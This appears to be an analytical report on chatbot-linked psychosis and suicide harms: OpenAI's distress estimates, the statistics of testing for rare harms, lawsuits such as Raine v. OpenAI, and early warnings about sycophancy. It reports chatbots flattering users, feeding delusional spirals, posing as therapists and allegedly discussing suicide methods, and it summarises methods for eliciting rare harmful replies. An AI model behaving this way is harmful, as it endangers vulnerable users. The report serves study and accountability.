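The label "AI psychosis" covers all these situations, which is why many clinicians are wary of it. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* says that it is not a clinical diagnosis and that people use it for both new delusions and existing ones that deepen. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, accepts "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing but finds that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom instead of a diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues want clearer terms for what they consider a mixed set of experiences.

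Clinicians have given warnings despite doubts about the label. Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions, accepts that his Danish study does not prove causation but says enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His warning is reasonable, because a patient who avoids chatbots during an episode loses little if Østergaard is wrong. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel points out that nobody knows how many people chatbots have helped, which matters more for policies that would restrict everyone's use.

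*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, uses more precise categories for the chatbot's role. The chatbot can be a catalyst that brings on symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a co-author of a harmful story, or merely the object of a delusion. The researchers included only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, so they would not count someone like Brooks unless he had such a diagnosis.

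### Evidence that could separate cause from amplification

The most useful evidence would be a record of what happened before the heavy chatbot use began. If the person's sleep, mood and beliefs were normal until then, the chatbot becomes a more plausible trigger, and if they had already changed, it probably amplified an existing illness. Chat logs provide dates but contain little about the rest of a person's life, so researchers would need to combine them with medical records and relatives' accounts. They would also need a comparison group of equally heavy users who did not become delusional.

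Changes to the software could provide stronger evidence about whether chatbots cause psychosis or amplify an existing illness. When a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic, researchers could check whether first episodes of psychosis fall more among its users than among similar people who use something else. If only relapses among people with an earlier diagnosis fell, that would suggest amplification.

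Mehta and colleagues note that inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, but a company could randomly vary a protection. For example, it could prompt some users earlier to start a fresh chat, as Adler recommends, and see whether their later messages contained fewer delusional claims. This would show whether the chatbot's design affects the course of a spiral, but not whether the users had been well beforehand, which the company could learn only from them or their doctors.

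## Why small tests miss rare harms

The chat-log studies of delusional spirals cannot show how common the spirals are. OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the closest figure to a rate, an estimate of the share of users whose chats showed signs of distress in a given week. The percentages are tiny, so a small test is unlikely to include any of these users.

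### What OpenAI counted

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

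Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated the number of people in each group. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some users twice. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review that assumes 900 million weekly users, estimates the first group at 630,000. Its message counts are wrong, because 0.01% of the 2.4 billion messages it cites is 240,000, not 2.4 million.

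These are signs that OpenAI found in conversations, not harms that ChatGPT caused. A user in the first row may have been ill for years, and ChatGPT may have made the illness worse, helped, or made no difference. The estimates also leave out, for example, someone who is psychotic but asks only for recipes. They might have left out Allan Brooks too, because the first row covers emergencies related to psychosis or mania and he showed little besides one false belief.

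Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor (2018), in *Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues*, reviewed 73 publications and found that a median of about 4 people in 1,000 in the general population had a psychotic disorder, whether at one point in time or over a year. That is more than five times OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy. Most people with such a disorder are not in an emergency in any given week, and those who are may not tell a chatbot.

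The figures on suicide are just as hard to compare. According to SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and substance abuse, 1.8% of American adults made a suicide plan during 2025, as did 5.1% of those aged 12 to 17. OpenAI's 0.15% covers one week. If ChatGPT's users made suicide plans at the same rate as American adults, and everyone who made a plan revealed it to ChatGPT in about four separate weeks of the year, the weekly figure would be about 0.15%. Nobody knows the actual number of weeks, so the comparison cannot show whether suicidal planning is more common or less common among users than among American adults.

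*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a Vanderbilt study, makes a similar comparison. It found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use among 215,712 people receiving mental health care, or 0.013%, and says this "converges with" OpenAI's estimates. But the study counted diagnosed patients over more than three years of medical notes, in which staff may not have mentioned chatbots, while OpenAI counted signs in one week of chats. Because the methods differ so much, even much closer rates would not necessarily support each other.

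### How many testers are enough

Suppose a developer picks testers at random from its users, and 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. The chance that *n* testers include none of these people is (1 − 0.0007)ⁿ. For 1,000 testers, this is about 50%. The developer would need about 4,300 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one.

A test can include one such person and still miss the harm. If the chatbot gave a harmful reply to one in ten such people, the developer would need about 43,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

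Finding out whether a new version makes matters worse takes many more. Suppose the share of users with these signs is *p*₁ = 0.07% with the old version and *p*₂ = 0.10% with the new one. At 800 million users, that is another 240,000 people a week. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions do not differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The test therefore needs about 148,000 users in each group.

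No red team is that large, and a start-up with 20,000 customers could not run the test. For OpenAI, however, two groups of 148,000 would be less than 0.04% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Sample size is therefore a poor excuse for not measuring whether more people showed signs of distress in the A/B test of April 2025, which measured whether they liked the update and came back.

### False alarms

These calculations assume that the developer can tell which users show the signs. In practice, the developer needs software to search the conversations, and even accurate software makes many mistakes when the signs are rare.

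A hypothetical classifier flags 90% of the people who show the signs (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (99% specificity). Among 100,000 users, 70 of whom show the signs, it correctly flags 63 and wrongly flags about 999 of the other 99,930. Only about 6% of its 1,062 alarms are right.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, but did not publish the accuracy of its own system. The hypothetical classifier would flag more than 1% of all users, about 15 times OpenAI's estimate, so the company's system must raise far fewer false alarms or its staff must have corrected for them. Either way, a small increase in false alarms could noticeably change the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged another 0.03% of users after a change of wording in its instructions, the result would look like the rise from 0.07% to 0.10% described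 above.

Random errors also make a real rise harder to detect. With the hypothetical classifier, the A/B test would need about 2.3 million users in each group instead of 148,000, because most of the cases it counted would be false alarms.

Using the classifier to help people is harder still. Among 800 million users, it would flag about 8.5 million a week, of whom roughly half a million would actually show the signs. People cannot read that many conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team unable to keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

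A second check can help, as it does in medicine. If another classifier of the same accuracy examined only the flagged users, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 85% of the users flagged by both would be real cases. Together, the two would catch 81% of real cases, compared with 90% for the first alone. But two classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, both could easily flag a novelist who is drafting a psychotic character's monologue.

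### Rare replies to the same request

A test can also miss a harm because the model rarely produces it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe reply on one attempt may get a harmful one on another. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, using its most probable wording, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was also 1.6% on the single attempt but 64% over 10,000 attempts, so a test with one attempt per request would have missed this difference between the two models.

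Asking every question 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, collected replies from the altered version, and gave each harmful one a weight of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that the original model would write it and *q* is the probability that the altered one would. If the original would write a certain reply once in 10,000 times and the altered version once in 10, each appearance counts as a thousandth. The average weight across all the replies, with harmless ones counted as zero, estimates how often the original model replies harmfully. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than repeatedly asking the original model.

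This requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for testers without that access, and estimates the risk of extreme resource consumption in 12 models.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated the probability *p* that each test request would produce the unwanted behaviour, then converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the ten riskiest requests, this score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they could extend the line to a much larger number. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but such a forecast would still be useful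 to a developer that had seen no failures.

Both teams mostly studied behaviour that a grader can recognise in a single reply, such as instructions for making a poison. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test requests resemble the ones real users will send. That assumption fails if the people most at risk never take part in the test.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

The calculation for 1,000 testers was optimistic because it assumed the developer chose them at random. Employees and paid red-teamers are mostly people well enough to hold a job. If they were one-tenth as likely as other users to show signs of psychosis or mania, the developer would need about 43,000 testers, instead of 4,300, for a 95% chance of including at least one who did.

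Written tests can also include too few rare cases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the queries in sets of health questions used to test AI. Only 73 of them, or 0.39%, mentioned suicidal thoughts, and 36 mentioned self-harm. Nine of the 73 were in conversational tests, the kind closest to how people use a chatbot, and most came from a collection of forum posts. Chance does not explain the shortage, since test writers can include as many people in crisis as they like. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), mental-health tests for chatbots check the quality of single replies, generic crisis behaviour and whether responses are clinically appropriate, but not what builds up over a long conversation.

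An afternoon's test also cannot reveal harms that take weeks to develop, even with a million participants. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of mental health harms linked to chatbots. In the 64 that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. The harm could have developed at any point in that time, and Brooks's spiral lasted under three weeks.

An average can also improve while some people become much worse off. Imagine that a new version raises the wellbeing of 99.85% of users by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale and lowers that of the remaining 0.15% by 20 points. The average rises by 0.07 points. With 800 million users, the new version would badly hurt 1.2 million people, yet a larger sample would only make the developer more confident that the average had improved. To notice the harm, the developer would have to look separately at the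 users who did worst, or know in advance which group to examine.

### Testing with vulnerable people

Developers could make these harms easier to detect by including more people at risk. If a developer could recruit from a population in which 5% showed signs of psychosis or mania, it would need only 59 people for a 95% chance of including at least one person with those signs. Detecting the same proportional rise as before, from 5% to about 7.1%, would take roughly 1,950 people in each group instead of 148,000.

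It is hard to know whom to recruit for a trial. One limited to people with a history of psychosis would mostly measure relapses, but 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first psychotic episode, and only 5.9% of the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mentioned earlier psychosis. Recruiting people who have had outpatient treatment might work better, since 24 of the Vanderbilt patients had previously had it. However, those patients all came from a mental health service, and only 32.4% of the 185 reports mentioned any earlier mental illness. Some respondents may have left it out, but a trial that recruited only through clinics would probably still miss many of the people at risk.

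Such a trial also has ethical limits. A person entering a manic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent. Even a trial of an added protection would need a clinician on call and a rule for stopping early. Finding participants by searching users' chats would be worse than recruiting openly, because the company would be judging people's sanity from private conversations. With the hypothetical classifier, it would be wrong about 94% of the people it approached.

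However, vulnerable people who are left out of trials can still end up in experiments. Each group of 148,000 in the A/B test above would contain about 100 people with signs of psychosis or mania. They would not have volunteered for a mental health study, and nobody would be checking on them. A small trial with consent and medical supervision would treat them better.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by oversampling conversations instead of people. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took real conversations and had a newer model write the next reply, which the user never saw. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Even a sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

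Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. Suppose 1% of conversations contain signs of distress, and the developer tests the new model on 50,000 of them. If 100 get a bad reply, the rate is 0.2% within that group and 0.002% of all conversations. A random sample of 50,000 conversations would contain one such failure on average. The method exposes no users to the new model, but it also cannot show how they would have responded to its replies.

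### Crisis as a normal part of a large user base

A company can object that any product used by hundreds of millions of people will have many users in crisis. OpenAI makes this point in its post, where it calls emotional distress "universally present in human societies". Sam Altman made a starker version of it in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). About 15,000 people around the world die by suicide each week, he said, and if 10% of them use ChatGPT, then about 1,500 may have talked to it and died anyway. (The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 a year is slightly lower, at just under 14,000 a week.)

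The objection is right that neither the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning nor Altman's figure of 1,500 deaths is evidence that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Both numbers could be just as high if ChatGPT had no effect.

Anyone with a national health survey could have predicted before launch that a popular chatbot would hear from suicidal people every day, so their presence among its users is a poor reason for not testing. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes chatbots as de facto crisis support, although developers did not design them for conversations about mental health. Unlike a phone company, which also carries calls from people in crisis, a chatbot's developer can change the replies they receive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "maybe we could have said something better", and the company estimated that its updated model gave 65% fewer replies that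 fell short of its own standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

The large number of people already in crisis also makes it harder to detect harm that a chatbot causes. If Altman's estimate of 1,500 deaths a week were exactly right, chance alone would typically move the weekly total up or down by about 39. If a chatbot caused or prevented 15 deaths a week, the effect could not be distinguished from that variation. Randomly giving users different versions of the chatbot solves this problem because both groups start with the same troubles on average, but only if the company also finds out what happened to them outside the chat.

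## How the harms came to light

OpenAI can read a user's conversations but seldom learns what happened to the user. A family that knows what happened often hasn't seen the conversations, as Sewell Setzer's parents had not. It matters who reports a harm because each source has only part of the evidence and makes its own kind of mistake.

### Which channel came first

| Harm | Earliest known signal | How the public learned of it |
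|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes from open image models | Images that users shared on 4chan, August 2022 | TechCrunch |
| Undressing with Grok | Users' public requests on X | 404 Media, May 2025 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | A British energy firm's loss, 2019 | The firm's insurer, through The Wall Street Journal |
| Dependence on Replika | Users' posts on Reddit, from 2017 | The posts themselves, then academic research in 2022 |
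| Harm to teenagers on Character.AI | Conversations stored by the company | A mother's lawsuit, October 2024 |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | OpenAI's own testers, April 2025 | Users' complaints online |
| Delusional spirals | Emails to OpenAI's executives, March 2025 | Users and relatives who spoke to journalists |

Journalists reported harms quickly when the evidence was public, as it was with Grok's output on X. But nobody outside the company could see a Character.AI chatbot's messages to a 14-year-old boy, so that harm stayed hidden until his mother sued.

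OpenAI itself disclosed its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but only after users had complained. The emails to OpenAI's executives became known when The New York Times interviewed people at the company. Other companies may have had early warnings that never became public.

Reporters also favour cases that are dramatic and well documented. Allan Brooks had a transcript of more than a million words and had recovered enough to explain it. Someone who slowly lost touch with two friends while talking to a chatbot would make a poor news story, even if this happened to far more people. Press coverage can therefore establish that a harm exists, but it is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

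### Victims, support groups and regulators

Victims often complain to the company first, as Brooks did, and he got mostly generic replies. Support groups such as the Human Line Project can connect people with similar experiences to one another and to researchers. These groups also hear about lost jobs and marriages that never appear in a chat log. But a person in a delusional spiral thinks he has made a discovery and has no reason to contact a support group, so most reports will come late or from relatives. People who used a chatbot heavily without harm don't contact these groups either.

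Other victims stay quiet out of shame, particularly after a fraud or a sexual conversation. Some people cannot report the harm because they do not know about it, such as a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her and kept it to himself.

Anyone in the United States can complain to the FTC about ChatGPT. A complaint can reach the agency long before a lawsuit or an academic study, and it may describe a harm that no company has a category for. But each complaint is one person's account, usually without the full conversation, and the FTC does not investigate every one. Complaints might rise because of more harm, more users or a recent news story. As with fraud, few victims complain to any agency, so a low count does not show that harm is rare. The FTC can learn more by demanding information from companies, as it did in its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots.

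### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit is slower than any of these but can force a company to hand over documents. The best-known one against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued the company and Sam Altman on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note.

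According to Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems found 377 messages with self-harm content. The 377 messages are the more serious evidence, because they suggest that the company's software detected the danger but nobody intervened as a result. ChatGPT's higher count of mentions is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would include any messages urging him to call a suicide hotline.

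The family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. The lawyers attribute the one-week figure to "reports", quote employees who criticised the process, and point to the resignations of senior safety researchers. All this was already public, so the lawsuit has not yet added much evidence for the allegation.

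In another argument, the lawyers infer from OpenAI's own figures that the company tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before release. In the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The inference would fit OpenAI's admission, published on the day the family sued, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But the GPT-5 system card is not a full record of how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o 15 months earlier, and the longer tests may have used harder requests as well as more turns.

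The complaint also shows that one side's account can be selective. Near the beginning, it describes instructions from May 2024 that told ChatGPT to give users a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". About 25 pages later, it quotes the whole passage, which also told ChatGPT to provide crisis resources and encourage people to seek support. The family argues that OpenAI should have kept its earlier rule of refusing to discuss self-harm. Refusing might have prevented some of the replies they describe, but it could also leave a suicidal person with no answer.

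OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company denied causing the death and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and said its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

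The counts of more than 100 referrals and 377 messages about self-harm could both be accurate. The referrals would not excuse a reply that helped him harm himself, and ChatGPT could have made a difference even if he had earlier suicidal thoughts. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of the defence, because OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to people in his position.

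### What the case has made public

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision. Publishing the transcripts would let outsiders check both accounts but would also expose a dead boy's private conversations.

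OpenAI's evaluation results, red-teaming reports and messages about the launch date could settle the argument about testing. Plaintiffs can request such records in discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. There is no sign yet that these records have become public through the Raine case. Even after a company hands over a document, a court may order that only the lawyers can see it, and a settlement can end the case before trial, as happened with Character.AI.

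San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), dated 3 February, combined the management of 12 California cases, including Raine's and Brooks's. It also paused them until a trial judge was assigned to the group and barred discovery motions in the meantime. The parties still had to discuss existing disputes over evidence in good faith. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that court processes can be lengthy and "at times, opaque", and asked people to reserve judgment.

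Courts can move faster when someone may be in immediate danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, little more than a week after she sued. The order did not make the logs public.

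### The wider litigation

The number of cases has grown quickly. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, some in people with no earlier mental health problems. By August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the coordinated California cases, which also name Microsoft as a defendant. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to pause it while the state cases continued.

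Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state's central claim is that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). The state also alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

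Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states rely on consumer protection law and also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. They want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and limits on developing AI that can improve itself.

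Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits therefore do not amount to eight separate findings of harm. They are better evidence of how seriously the states take the problem than of how often it occurs. Together with Florida's suit, they will put many of the same claims before nine state courts, whose judges may reach different conclusions.

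Four more private suits followed in San Francisco the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The count suggests that the conversations focused heavily on one idea, but it cannot show who kept returning to it, which the full transcript might.

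None of these cases appears to have a trial date yet.

### Incident databases

Incident databases make scattered cases easier to find, but they depend heavily on the other channels. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and groups news articles and other documents by incident. Its entry on Adam Raine includes OpenAI's statement about the lawsuit, so readers have material from both sides. The number of documents in an entry reflects how much attention the case received, not how serious it was.

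The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates more of the work. Software summarises news coverage and classifies it as describing an incident, in which harm has occurred, or only a hazard. For voice-cloning scams, the stated reason for choosing "incident" was that the article said criminals were using cloned voices and people were losing money. That reasoning included no check on whether the article was right. This is how an unsupported claim of "hundreds of millions" in losses could end up in a database that looks official, although the monitor warns readers not to treat its entries as the OECD's views.

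The channels also draw on one another. A newspaper reports that OpenAI shortened its tests, a lawyer cites the report in a complaint, other newspapers cover the complaint, and a database collects the coverage. All four rest on the first newspaper report, so they are not independent sources. Databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm people have reported, and each entry leads back to documents that a researcher can check.

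### What companies know and choose to publish

A company that runs its own chatbot can often see trouble before anyone else, but it may not tell anyone. Edelson PC (2026) describes lawsuits over a shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user. According to the complaints, OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the police and instead closed the user's account, and the user then opened another. The firm represents the plaintiffs, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly.

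Companies can also publish figures that are true but unhelpful. In reply to the eight states, OpenAI said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If 1% of them spent five hours a day on it, they would add only three minutes to that average. Adam Raine's parents allege that he eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it. The share of teenagers who use ChatGPT for several hours a day would show the risk much better.

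OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning are useful, and no outsider could have produced them. But the company chose what to count and when to publish, and it did not say how accurate its detection software was. A company that publishes such figures also risks bad press that competitors can avoid by not collecting them.

### Mandatory incident reporting

A legal duty to report incidents could remove that advantage. Drug companies already have to report serious side effects, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Whether such a rule would have caught any of the harms in the table depends on how it is written.

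A rule requiring companies to report harms to a regulator would miss nearly all of these cases if it set a high threshold. The Californian law behind xAI's risk framework, for example, addresses catastrophes, but chatbots and image tools have mostly harmed people one at a time. A rule that covered any death would include Adam Raine's, but a company often doesn't know that a user has died until the family or the police tell it. The report would come too late to protect that user, though a regulator that received several could notice a pattern before the families found one another.

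Requiring a report whenever software detects danger would be too broad. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. No agency could read that many reports, many would be false alarms, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it would report them to the government.

A workable rule would probably combine individual reports of deaths and serious injuries with regular statistics on the warning signs. Regulators would have to set common definitions and require companies to publish error rates, or the company whose software missed the most warning signs would look the safest. Regulators would also need the power to inspect the underlying records. As with drug side-effect reports, a report would be a reason to investigate, not proof that the product caused the harm.

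Even this would miss much of the harm from nudification apps and cloned voices. The developer of an open-weight model does not see how people use it, and an anonymous website that sells fake nudes is unlikely to report itself. For those harms, regulators would still depend on victims, journalists and researchers, or could place the duty to report on app stores and payment firms, which they can identify.

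## What was foreseen, and how long recognition took

Published warnings preceded most of the seven harms, in one case by almost half a century. How useful a warning could have been to a developer depends on whether it identified the kind of product, the people at risk and how the harm would happen.

### Weizenbaum on ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. The program picked out keywords such as "I" or "you" and turned the user's sentence into a question, like a psychotherapist who lets the client lead. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he later recalled that when his secretary tried it, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposure to a simple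 program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum seems to have meant the belief that ELIZA understood the person typing, or was itself a person. His remark predicted very well how people would feel about Replika, and he did not limit it to people who were mentally ill. It predicted Allan Brooks's spiral much less well. Weizenbaum was writing about brief conversations, and ELIZA could not tell anyone that a theory was right because it only repeated people's words back to them. His remark gave later developers a reason to study attachment but did not suggest a particular test.

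Not all of his contemporaries shared his alarm. John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, replied that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. Defenders of companion chatbots now make a similar argument. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan had imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a "tested" computer therapist for a few dollars.

### The DeepMind list of 2021

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, 11 classed as "observed" and 10 as "anticipated". Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and they finished the work more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

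Two of the anticipated risks closely match later cases. One was fraud, including scams in which a model imitates a victim's relative or colleague, and the other was people relying too much on a chatbot that seemed human. To illustrate the second risk, the researchers invented a user who feels anxious and sad and wants therapy or a friend, and a chatbot that claims to be a fully qualified therapist. Megan Garcia later alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had made much the same claim to her son. Weidinger and colleagues also pointed out that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on the more accurate model.

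The list comes closest to delusional spirals in one sentence about misinformation, where the researchers mention that a model can make people more confident of an unsupported opinion they already hold. They were worried about political polarisation, not mental illness. They left out models that combine language with images, so the list does not cover fake nudes, and the impersonation it covers is mainly written. They also expected to miss risks that only become visible with time.

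Developers can reasonably be expected to know about the list. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from many such documents, used a later version of the list as its starting framework, partly because that version and related papers were among the most cited in the field.

Warnings about images came from other sources, including the DeepNude app and Stability AI's own ban on impersonation. After Stable Diffusion's release, the AI artist Denis Shiryaev used it to make a fake nude and found it easy. The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt* (2022) reports his warning that anyone with even one photo online was at risk. His warning accurately described the nudification apps that followed, but it came after the model's weights were public.

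### Experiments on sycophancy

By 2021, some AI researchers suspected that training models on people's ratings would teach the models to please the raters. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues ran experiments in which users stated a view, and found that models tended to give answers that agreed with it. It was still unclear whether this happened in finished products, or whether the ratings caused it.

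Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more highly if the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised for correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

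To find out whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used for training, in which people had chosen the better reply of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this model:

*p* = σ(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃)

Here *p* is the probability that people preferred reply A to reply B. Each *φ* is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each *α* is that feature's influence. The function σ converts the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though truthfulness helped too.

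No feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that agreed with the user would win at most about 56 of 100 otherwise equal comparisons. Nobody would notice such a slight preference by reading a few comparisons, but training can apply it repeatedly. But when Sharma and colleagues used a model of people's preferences to select replies or train a language model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

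This was a specific warning for OpenAI. It covered two of the company's models, identified a cause that OpenAI would later suspect in the April 2025 update, and came with published tests that anyone could use. The test in which users claim to have written a passage closely resembles asking ChatGPT about one's own business plan. Eighteen months later, OpenAI still had no such test in its release process, although by its own account staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

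The published tests might not have caught that update. The researchers measured wrong answers and biased feedback, and did not predict what flattery could do to someone in distress. Researchers also still disagree about the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, does not separate the force of the user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer. But a developer can count how often its chatbot flatters people without first settling the cause.

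### Østergaard's editorial and the GPT-4o system card

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He suggested that it might be unsettling to talk to something that seems so much like a person while knowing that it is not one. In one of his invented examples, a patient who has been up all night with a chatbot has just emailed Al Gore a hypothesis for saving the planet from carbon emissions. Less than two years later, Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency about his own discovery.

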